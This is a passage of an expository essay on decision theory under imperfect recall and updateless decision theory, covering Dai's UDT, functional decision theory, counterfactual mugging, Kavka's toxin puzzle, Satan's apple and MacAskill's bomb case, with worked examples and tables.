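The driver's problem is easy to solve from the bar, but larger ones are not. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the best policy for a forgetful agent as equivalent to finding the highest point of a polynomial, as the driver did with $4p - 3p^2$. With many situations and acts, this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Of the 61 problems built for the paper, a leading commercial program solved only tiny ones.

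They therefore looked for policies that a causalist would have no reason to change at any single point. Such policies are much easier to find, though they are not necessarily the best. Regret matching, a family of methods that programmers had used mainly for games like poker, found them faster than standard methods did, often by orders of magnitude, and the policies it found were at least as good.

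These problems matter partly because designers have reasons to make software forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill without storing information about her, and AI agents that people test in simulation before using them in the real world. Such a test is most informative if the agent can't tell which setting it is in, so it must not remember earlier tests, which puts it in the absent-minded driver's position. A team whose members can't communicate has a similar problem, because when one member acts, the team has in effect forgotten what the others know.

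With more than one player, forgetting can leave a game without a stable solution. In one example, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. She has to favour neither side to keep the goalkeeper guessing, but if she chooses at random both times, half of her kicks fail because the choices don't match. She would do better to pick one side and stick to it, but the goalkeeper could then learn which side to cover.

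An agent who forgets only sometimes can be harder to analyse than one who always does. Suppose the driver would recognise the first exit, but at the second could not tell which exit he had reached. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that in problems of this kind, the best plan may no longer look best when the agent reconsiders a single act, and that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

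Forgetting can be an advantage against an opponent. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) studies a negotiation in which one side makes offers until a deadline and the other can't tell how many rounds remain. If the responder always knew which round was last, it would then accept any offer worth more than nothing, so the proposer could wait until that round. A responder that doesn't know can credibly refuse a poor offer, because a better one may follow. Wittbrodt proves that this responder behaves as if it had committed in advance to a single rule for every round, such as a negotiating committee's mandate. The proposer may then make concessions to avoid a breakdown. In some equilibria, though, the responder also refuses a poor offer in the final round, and both sides get nothing.

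## How does updateless decision theory choose?

In an updateless decision theory, an agent finds the policy that is best by its prior and performs the act that policy assigns to its actual observation. It never compares acts after making the observation, so it avoids the conflict between its best policy and its best later act.

The idea developed on LessWrong in 2009. Vladimir Nesov had argued there for months that an agent should apply expected utility to its whole strategy instead of to single decisions. He devised counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 after a lost coin toss, to show where this makes a difference. Gary Drescher had already published a similar case in a book, and Nesov didn't think the idea was especially new. But Nesov's comments were scattered and hard to follow, and the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote the version that caught on. Dai credited Nesov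 with the solution and himself with restating it clearly.

### The output with the best logical consequences

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. To compare Y with another output Z, Dai considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X and what would follow if it returned Z.

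Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y. The choice also affects programs that run different code S′, if S′ always gives the same outputs as S. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They depend on what S computes, whether or not the agent's physical act causes them. If a predictor filled a box yesterday by running a copy of the agent's code, the box's contents are still a logical consequence of the agent's choice today.

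Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program describes its universe, its designer gives it a list of programs that it cares about, and a utility function over the ways in which they could all run. On receiving X, the agent takes each possible output in turn, estimates how the programs would run if S returned it, and works out the expected utility. It then returns the output with the highest figure. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity as

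$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here $E$ is one complete way all the programs could run, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that they would run that way if the agent returned $Y$ on input $X$.

The function $M$ comes from a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition". It would estimate, for example, how likely a predictor's code is to forecast payment if S returns "pay". Dai specified what to maximise but not how to build this subroutine, which is the hardest part of the theory. He described two open problems: how to reason under mathematical uncertainty, and how to translate someone's preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

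This procedure never reduces a program's probability because X rules it out. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has heard "tails" still gives the heads case its full prior weight, because its output on "tails" affects what the predictor pays there. Often, though, a program never runs S on X and doesn't depend on that output in any other way. It then adds the same amount to the score of every possible output, so the agent can ignore it when comparing them. Dai's agent takes this shortcut only where it is valid. The doctor took the same shortcut when she ignored the worlds with result B.

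### Predicting the colours of ten balls

Dai uses an urn to show that this agent can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Giving that colour a probability of 1 scores 0, and a prediction of 0.5 scores −1 whichever colour is drawn.

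The agent's input is the list of colours drawn so far. It cares about its average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the ten balls could come out, each with equal weight. Consider its answer to the input "red". In half of the orders the first ball is white, so the agent never receives that input and its answer to it has no effect. In the other half, four of the nine remaining balls are red, and an answer of $p$ has an average score of

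$$\tfrac{4}{9}\log_2 p + \tfrac{5}{9}\log_2 (1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is 4/9, the value a Bayesian would also get after conditioning on one red ball. The updateless agent reaches the same answer without changing the weight of any order.

Dai's sample run went as follows:

| Draw | Prediction for red | Colour drawn | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | Red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | Red | −2.17 |
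| 3 | 0.38 | White | −2.85 |
| 4 | 0.43 | White | −3.66 |
| 5 | 0.50 | Red | −4.66 |
| 6 | 0.40 | Red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 0.25 | Red | −7.98 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | White | −7.98 |

The best policy earns −7.98 whatever the order, because it gives each of the 252 possible colour sequences the same overall probability. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10. Dai notes that the agent could deduce the rule "red balls left divided by balls left". It could also get close by generating many random policies and keeping the one with the best average score.

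Despite the name, an updateless agent responds to evidence, and its prediction falls from 0.5 to 0 as the red balls come out. It uses its observation to find which entry of the policy to carry out, so it needs accurate information as much as any other agent does, but it doesn't use the observation to score the policies again. An agent that did would make the same predictions in the urn case, because each prediction affects only the runs in which the agent makes it. The two agents' choices differ when an entry also matters in worlds where the agent observes something else, or when it affects what the agent observes.

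### From one answer to the whole table

Dai had assumed that an agent choosing the best output for each input would have the best policy overall. In 2010 he found an apparent counterexample, which he restates in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

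The copy with number 1 considers returning A. The result depends on what the program returns on input 2, and supposing that it returns A on input 1 doesn't determine that. Nothing favours either letter, so the copy may break the tie alphabetically. The copy with number 2 reasons the same way, so both return A and get nothing.

Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. He called the new version UDT 1.1, and people now call the original UDT 1.0.

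| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | **$10** |
| B | A | **$10** |
| B | B | $0 |

There is still a tie, between the two mappings in the middle. But the copies now make the same calculation from the same starting point, before either has used its number, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on "A on 1, B on 2", each copy then looks at its number and returns the matching letter. In McAllister's notation, the agent calculates

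$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

for every mapping $f$, finds the best one, $f^*$, and returns $f^*(X)$. The input does not appear in the formula. The agent needs it only for the last step, and if it remembers $f^*$ it never has to repeat the calculation.

One could make UDT 1.0 succeed in this game by giving it a mathematical intuition that is certain the second copy will return B. The first copy would then return A, and a suitable intuition about the first copy would lead the second to return B. But whoever wrote these intuitions would have to solve the game first.

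UDT 1.0 can also go wrong when there is no tie. In an example from LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between \$10 and \$20. The agent gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Let $q$ be the probability that it would have chosen \$20 on the other side, and suppose its present choice gives it no evidence about that. Then choosing \$20 is worth 20$q$ and choosing \$10 is worth 10(1 − $q$). If $q$ is below 1/3, an agent using UDT 1.0 takes \$10 because it expects that it would probably have taken \$10 on the other side too. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole mappings and always takes \$20.

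Even a complete mapping from inputs to outputs leaves out how the agent arrives at its output, which can affect the outcome. Dai describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ steps and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box within that time. The agent itself has $10^{200}$ free steps of computation, but if it uses too many before deciding to take one box, the box will be empty. In another case, the agent picks one of a million boxes, and the predictor has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to pick. Here the agent does well only if its reasoning is hard to predict.

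Dai responded with UDT2, in which the agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He never made UDT2 precise and is not very happy with it.

### Choosing a rule without conditioning on the observation

MacDermott and colleagues compare updateless theories with the older ones by writing each as a formula. Let $D$ be the agent's act, $\tilde{D}$ its decision rule, $O$ its observation and $U$ its utility. The symbol "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its value carries no information about its usual causes.

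| Theory | What the agent maximises |
| --- | --- |
| EDT | $E[U \mid D=d,\ O=o]$ |
| CDT | $E[U \mid do(D=d),\ O=o]$ |
| Functional decision theory | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$ |

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent should choose how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave, including any instance that a predictor runs. Unlike EDT and CDT, FDT does not condition on the observation. It intervenes on the agent's decision rule instead of on the act.

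MacDermott and colleagues explain why switching from acts to rules isn't enough. With the transparent boxes, the rule of taking one box is valuable because it raises the chance of seeing the million. An agent that conditions on having seen the million sets that chance to 1 under every rule. The rules then differ only by the extra $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues add that, for a single decision, it is hard to think of a reasonable problem where choosing a rule instead of an act would change what an agent that conditions on its observation does. They therefore prefer the word "updateless" to "policy selection".

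Dropping the observation without switching to rules fails too. A doctor who did that would have to choose one treatment for both test results, so she would give everyone the mild drug and gain nothing from the test.

Updateless choice also changes what an agent should do about threats. In the LessWrong entry's example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something, carrying out the threat only adds to her loss. Game theorists usually require subgame perfection, a condition that excludes solutions relying on such threats. An updateless Alice carries out the threat if people seldom steal from someone who would, because she then seldom has to beat anyone up.

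MacDermott and colleagues combine the choice between updating and not updating with three ways of linking a choice to its outcome, which gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
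| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against an opponent with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither observes anything before choosing that could tell the two apart, so updating makes no difference. Updateless CDT uses a physical notion of causation, under which changing the agent's policy doesn't change the twin's, so the agent defects. In FDT, intervening on the agent's policy changes what the shared code computes, so the twin's policy changes too.

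This makes FDT hard to apply. A causalist could in principle learn what she needs from an experiment that assigns acts at random to similar agents, and an updateless causalist could assign rules at random. An agent using EDT only needs to observe what similar agents do and how they fare. But nobody knows what experiment would show what would happen if a piece of code computed something other than what it does. Schwarz objects that an agent using FDT must suppose that a mathematical function whose actual output is A has output B, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities on that supposition. Dai doesn't explain how his "mathematical intuition" would calculate them either.

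MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to differ only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers think are not well defined. The LessWrong entry places Dai's own theory closer to EDT, while MacDermott and colleagues would group it with FDT. They also point out that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, selects only the output for the current observation, much like UDT 1.0. However, MacDermott and colleagues' formula treats FDT as selecting the whole rule.

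### A causalist who chooses policies

Someone who thinks choices should be judged by what they cause can still evaluate policies. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends a policy-based form of CDT. This version keeps CDT's causal account of dependence, but gives a central role to predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act. Barnett mainly has artificial agents in mind, because others can copy them or read their source code.

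An agent following updateless decision theory does not condition on observations made at certain times. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive, but argues that predictors and simulations could not otherwise affect the decision in the right way. He also thinks it is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker in the desert does.

A lot then depends on what a policy is and when the agent has it. An act performed today can't cause yesterday's forecast. If the policy is a disposition the agent already had yesterday, it can cause the forecast, but a critic may ask in what sense the agent is choosing it today. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this difficulty by adding the decision rule to the causal model as a separate variable, with arrows to both the forecast and the act. This makes the calculation clear, but it doesn't explain how an agent who has already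 received the forecast could still intervene on the rule.

The model does help to state problems properly. Suppose a predictor must show the agent an accurate forecast of her act, but her rule is to take one box only if the million is missing. Any forecast will then be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that a forecast should depend on the agent's rule, for example on what she would do if she saw the million. The predictor can forecast that accurately whatever her rule is.

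### When a plan counts as evidence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that act and observe many times. They find two natural ways to extend EDT. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next act. A policy-evidential agent also treats as evidence everything it would do later, including in situations that will never arise. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the next act, $e$ the next observation and $\pi$ the agent's policy for later steps, the two agents use

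$$P(e \mid h,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(e \mid h,a,\pi)$$

Both condition on the history, so neither is updateless, even though one of them evaluates whole policies.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a variant of the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people fond of cats and later makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but people with the parasite are more likely to do it. Before meeting any kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Paying the doctor lowers the agent's utility by 4, and the illness lowers it by 10.

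Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of being infected. Doing nothing then loses 5 on average, which is more than the doctor's fee, so the action-evidential agent goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent first considers that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. That is a sign of good health, so it lowers its estimate of the risk, and if the estimate falls below 40%, it stays at home. Critics of EDT will find this worse than the original mistake about smoking, because the agent forgoes treatment on account of how it would treat a kitten it may never see.

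CDT has only one natural extension to sequences of acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of the agent's future acts gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone, because intervening on a later act gives no evidence about earlier events. This result is consistent with the distinction between CDT and updateless CDT, because Everitt and colleagues intervene on each act when its turn comes, which leaves any existing forecast unchanged, while MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the rule that the predictor examines.

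Without that kind of intervention, a causal agent has to pay to commit itself. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both of Newcomb's boxes. The causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. The fine makes taking one box the better act, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with about $700,000. Both evidential agents would take one box without the contract, so they keep the $300,000.

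### Conditioning on "if I observe this, I do that"

An evidentialist who wants to be updateless can't condition on her observation, but she still wants her act to depend on it. She might try conditioning on a conditional, such as "if it rains, I take an umbrella". In probability theory, one conditions on an event, and it is not obvious which event this conditional is.

Suppose the chance of rain is 50%, and the agent thinks she would take her umbrella on 90% of rainy days. Her utility is 0 on a dry day, −1 in rain with an umbrella and −4 in rain without one. She could read the conditional "if it rains, I take my umbrella" as ruling out rain without an umbrella, and rescale the probabilities of the remaining cases.

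| Plan if it rains | Case ruled out | Chance of rain afterwards | Apparent value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | Rain, no umbrella (0.05) | 0.45/0.95 = 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Leave the umbrella | Rain, umbrella (0.45) | 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 | **−0.36** |

She seems to do better by planning to leave the umbrella and get wet if it rains. She would hardly ever leave it in the rain, so planning to do so rules out most of the rainy cases and makes a dry day look likely. Everitt and colleagues consider whether their policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely this way. They conclude that it usually couldn't, because their theory requires a plan that the agent would still think best once it was raining. An updateless agent doesn't have this safeguard, since it is meant to carry out the plan even if the act then looks worse.

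She could instead keep the chance of rain at 50% and change only what she does on rainy days. The umbrella plan is then worth −0.5 and the other plan −2, so she sensibly chooses the umbrella plan. But on this reading no plan can change the probability of an observation. With the transparent boxes, planning to take one box would not make the million more likely to appear, so the agent would take both.

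A possible repair is to apply the conditional to every instance of the agent at once, including the one the predictor simulates. The simulated agent's act can then affect what the real agent sees. But the agent has to know in advance where all its instances are.

UDT 1.1 and updateless EDT avoid the conditional by treating the agent's whole rule as a single fact. Both need a probability for each way the world could go under each rule, including rules that the agent is almost certain it does not follow. The rain example shows that we can't get these probabilities just by deleting the cases in which the agent breaks the rule.

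### A program that takes one box

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built software agents that implement a small version of policy choice. These infra-Bayesian agents do update, but in a way that keeps their later choices consistent with their plans. The researchers gave one agent a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The predictor could read the agent's policy, and its accuracy ranged from 50% (guesswork) to 100%.

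If the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, taking one box pays 10$\alpha$ on average and taking both pays 11 − 10$\alpha$, so one box is better when the accuracy is above 55%. The agent took one box above that level and both boxes below it, and its average reward over 1,000 rounds matched the best available. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to which it could apply its worst-case reasoning. It succeeded because its model of the world let the forecast depend on its policy. An evidentialist with the same figures would have made the same choices.

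## Should an agent keep to the best policy after learning that it has lost?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows an updateless theory pays the predictor $100 after losing the coin toss, although she knows she will get nothing for it. We can suppose that she will never meet the predictor again and that nobody will find out what she did.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* distinguishes four reasons that could persuade someone to pay if she doesn't already follow an updateless theory. The reasons rest on different assumptions.

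| Reason to pay | What it assumes | Does it cover someone who had no chance to commit herself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She bound herself to pay | She had an opportunity to do so before she met the predictor | No |
| She cares about the world where the coin landed heads | That world exists, or matters to her anyway | Yes |
| She may be a simulation | The predictor forecasts by simulating her, and a simulation would care about the real agent | Yes |
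| The other theories fail | Their failures are real, and worse than those of updateless theories | Yes |

Under both CDT and EDT, an agent who foresees the toss should bind herself to pay. Since she can't foresee every such problem, she might make one general commitment to act in each case as she would now want to bind herself to act. Forum writers call the resulting theories "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT". Suppose the predictor made its forecast last week and the agent committed herself yesterday. Under Son of CDT she refuses to pay, because her commitment can't have caused the earlier forecast. Under Son of EDT she may pay, because her commitment is evidence about the forecast.

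Caring about other possible worlds can give an agent a reason to pay even if she made no earlier commitment. Modal realists believe that every possible world exists, and a contributor to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* thinks that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits this view very well. If the coin landed heads in another real world, paying here is evidence that the agent's counterpart there received $10,000. An evidentialist who cares equally about both worlds will therefore pay, but a causalist won't, because nothing she does can affect another world. Someone who wants money only in her own world also has no such reason to pay, even if other worlds exist.

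The possibility of being a simulation can give even a causalist a reason to keep to the best policy, as it did in Newcomb's problem. *Disentangling four motivations* adds two complications. A rough simulation that takes little compute might not choose as the agent does. The predictor might also simulate someone who reasons as she does but wants something else. If the agent wants paperclips and the simulation wants staplers, neither has a causal reason to make sacrifices for the other.

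Finally, someone might adopt an updateless theory because she has rejected its rivals. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that CDT and EDT both face counterexamples and that FDT avoids them. Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causalists don't accept the supposed counterexamples to CDT, and that evidentialists have answers to theirs. A more persuasive objection, according to *Disentangling four motivations*, is that agents who update need beliefs about which of several possible observers they are, and these beliefs can lead them into losing bets, as they could with the absent-minded driver.

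### Binding oneself and then acting

Philosophers were arguing about the commitment reason long before anyone described counterfactual mugging. In 1983 Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm (Somers 2010, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*). You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

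Once you have the money, you have no reason to drink the toxin. You can work this out tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that a reason to have an intention is not a reason to act on it, and that people can't form an intention just because they would benefit from having it. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model of the choice, judged the action it recommended to be irrational, and drew a lesson from that failure about what intentions are.

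David Gauthier thought that you should drink. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Schwarz considers a forerunner of FDT, he argued that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. By that standard, the loser of the coin toss should pay. In 1994 he defended a narrower test, that an agent should carry out a plan if she can expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. He used this test to distinguish promises from threats. Someone who keeps a burdensome promise may still be better off than if she had never made it, but someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it.

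The test separates cases that updateless theories treat alike:

| Problem | Result of keeping to the plan | Likely result without the plan | What the test recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing | Drink |
| Hitchhiker, now in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Left in the desert | Pay |
| Coin toss where the predictor asks for $100 either way | $9,900 | $0 | Pay |
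| Original coin toss, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The hitchhiker has already benefited from being someone who pays, whereas the loser of the original toss never benefits. That seems a good reason to treat them differently, and it may explain why many people who would pay the driver would not pay the predictor. But an agent who expects to use Gauthier's test will refuse to pay after tails, so the predictor will give her nothing on heads. Before the toss, she would therefore rather be someone who ignores the test.

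Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice makes no exception for plans that turn out badly. In his view, an agent who adopted a plan because it was best can rationally carry it out, even if she would choose differently without a plan. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans, and rationally implementable if each step would be rational when its time came. For a causalist, a plan to pay after tails is choosable before the toss but not implementable. McClennen thinks that choosing the plan can make it implementable.

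### Should a theory be blamed when the agent can't bind herself?

A causalist can say that the agent who refuses to pay is unlucky rather than irrational. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this kind of answer in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with the story of Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he soon finishes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden. In Meacham's version, from *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

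Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking the one in front of her gets her a little more apple and doesn't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she takes it. By the same reasoning she takes every piece, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she could stop after a million pieces and keep nearly the whole value of the apple.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice can't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take each piece. They see nothing to criticise in a series of choices if each one is rational. They say Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, which is not a failure of rationality. They compare her to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and can't affect what the others say, so should recommend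 taking piece 37.

Meacham replies that giving Eve a way to bind herself changes the problem. Showing that she would have been fine in a different situation does not defend a theory that leads her to disaster in this one. The defence would work if every theory led to the same disaster, but Meacham describes one that doesn't. Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, given her initial probabilities and utilities. She does not need to have made a plan or to have unusual willpower. The theory permits Eve to stop in time, and it requires the loser of the coin toss to pay, even if she had never heard of the predictor before.

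Eve's case supports Meacham's theory better than it supports paying. Stopping in time makes Eve better off in the actual world, whereas paying after tails makes an agent worse off in it. One can therefore blame CDT for Eve's expulsion and still think that the loser of the toss should keep her money.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

Demski writes in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Before any predictor examined her, an agent who uses CDT and can edit her own mind would remove her tendency to refuse. An updateless agent has no such reason to change. *Updateless Decision Theory* compares agents who change their minds in this way to people who set an alarm at night and keep pressing snooze in the morning, because they give too much weight to what is close in time.

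The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent who refuses, because she has learned that she lost the toss, whereas the person in bed has learned nothing overnight that should change her mind. But the agent knew beforehand that she might learn this, and the doctor in the earlier example could learn her test result without abandoning her plan.

Meacham explains when we should worry that a theory doesn't recommend itself. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads but will forget this before she can bet. She would like her future self to bet on heads regardless, but no sensible theory would recommend that to someone who had forgotten how it landed. This shows only that she will have worse information. An alcoholic might also wish to be someone who goes to the bar and doesn't drink, though she should stay at home because she knows she would drink. Meacham therefore considers only agents who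 expect to condition on their evidence, keep the same values and follow their theory. Even for these agents, EDT doesn't recommend itself in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and CDT doesn't recommend itself in the Satan's apple case.

Even so, a causalist who rewrites herself will follow Son of CDT and won't be fully updateless. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) argues that the difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting our choices in enough detail to tell someone who will later make the commitment from someone who is already updateless.

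The post proposes that we make a "great commitment" to act from now on as we would have wanted to bind ourselves to act. It treats keeping this commitment as loyalty to one's past self, and it gives up the claim that the resulting acts are rational in the usual sense. That makes paying easier to understand, since people do sometimes get out of bed because they told themselves to the night before. The post acknowledges that whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake is a question for psychology. But calling it loyalty concedes much of what critics of updateless theories say, and it gives someone who loses the toss before making any commitment no reason to pay.

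A good reason to change oneself may not be a reason to act on the change, as an example from Derek Parfit shows. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence sensible. Supporters of paying can answer that their agent, unlike the man, has lost none of her ability to reason and can explain why she is paying, but her explanation will refer to $10,000 that she knows she won't get.

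### Which people should we compare?

Agents who pay get richer, which challenges the view that paying is irrational. Causalists face a similar challenge in Newcomb's problem, and they usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying, because it would persuade only someone who already agreed that taking one box was irrational. A better reply is to find cases where evidentialists also end up poorer.

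Arntzenius devised a case about a series of ten baseball games. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A causalist ignores the prediction and backs the Yankees, with an expected profit of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. An evidentialist backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she prefers winning $2 to $1 if she is told she will win, and losing $1 to $2 if she is told she will lose. Over ten games, the causalist expects to gain $7 and the evidentialist to lose $7.

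An evidentialist who had chosen her policy beforehand would have bet on the Yankees every time and taken only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. So if average wealth is the right test, updateless theories do better than both older theories. In counterfactual mugging, however, the result depends on whom we include in the average.

| People compared | Average for those who would pay | Average for those who would refuse |
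| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who enters the game | $4,950 | $0 |
| Those whose coin lands heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| Those whose coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |

Someone deciding whether to hand over the money is in the last group, where refusing does better. She can use the first row as a reason to pay only if she already thinks the winnings on heads should count, and that is the point in dispute. But she can't dismiss the first row just because she is in the last group, since updateless theorists deny that this is the group that matters.

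Schwarz makes the same objection with a case of blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and seldom threatens anyone who won't. FDT recommends refusing, since people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. One reader answered that if the blackmailer never erred, nobody who would refuse could be in this position. Schwarz replied that he meant a blackmailer who sometimes errs. The reader's answer would fail in counterfactual mugging, because even a perfect predictor asks for money from half of the people who would pay.

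He also imagines a woman deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She thinks her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that she have the child. Among people who exist, those who decline are happier. FDT does better here only if people who were never born count as having lost something.

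Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim about wealth to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader pointed out that one can invent such a punishment for any theory, so we learn nothing about FDT in particular from it. The reader is right about that example, but Schwarz doubts that anyone has defined fairness neutrally. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

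### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill argues for a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state she is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Paying after tails violates this principle.

Suppose you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

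Under the prior, always taking the left box has a 1 in $10^{24}$ chance of killing you, and always taking the right box costs $100. The first policy is better unless you would pay more than $10^{26}$ dollars to avoid burning to death. FDT therefore recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

One reader noticed that the result depends on what the predictor's simulation of you sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, the predictor learns nothing from its choice about what you would do on seeing a bomb, so an updateless agent can take the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rules this out by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb. The post also replaces the $100 with a few hours of cleaning up glitter. In its version, the agent weeps and curses the predictor but still takes the left box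 out of loyalty to his past self.

In a reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski compares this agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds and loses. Losing doesn't make the bet foolish. Demski thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across all the situations that account allows. In MacAskill's problem, agents who would take the left box almost never see a bomb.

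The comparison overlooks that the agent looking at the bomb can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back his bet. If the gambler could take it back, he would be foolish not to. Demski therefore needs the further claim that the agent should act as if her policy were already as fixed as a lost bet, and someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will deny that.

The bomb's rarity explains why taking the left box is a good policy, but it doesn't make the outcome any better for someone who has already seen the bomb. In the coin toss, the bad case comes up half the time and costs only $100, so paying is easier to accept, even though the argument for it is the same.

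### Judging the act and judging the disposition

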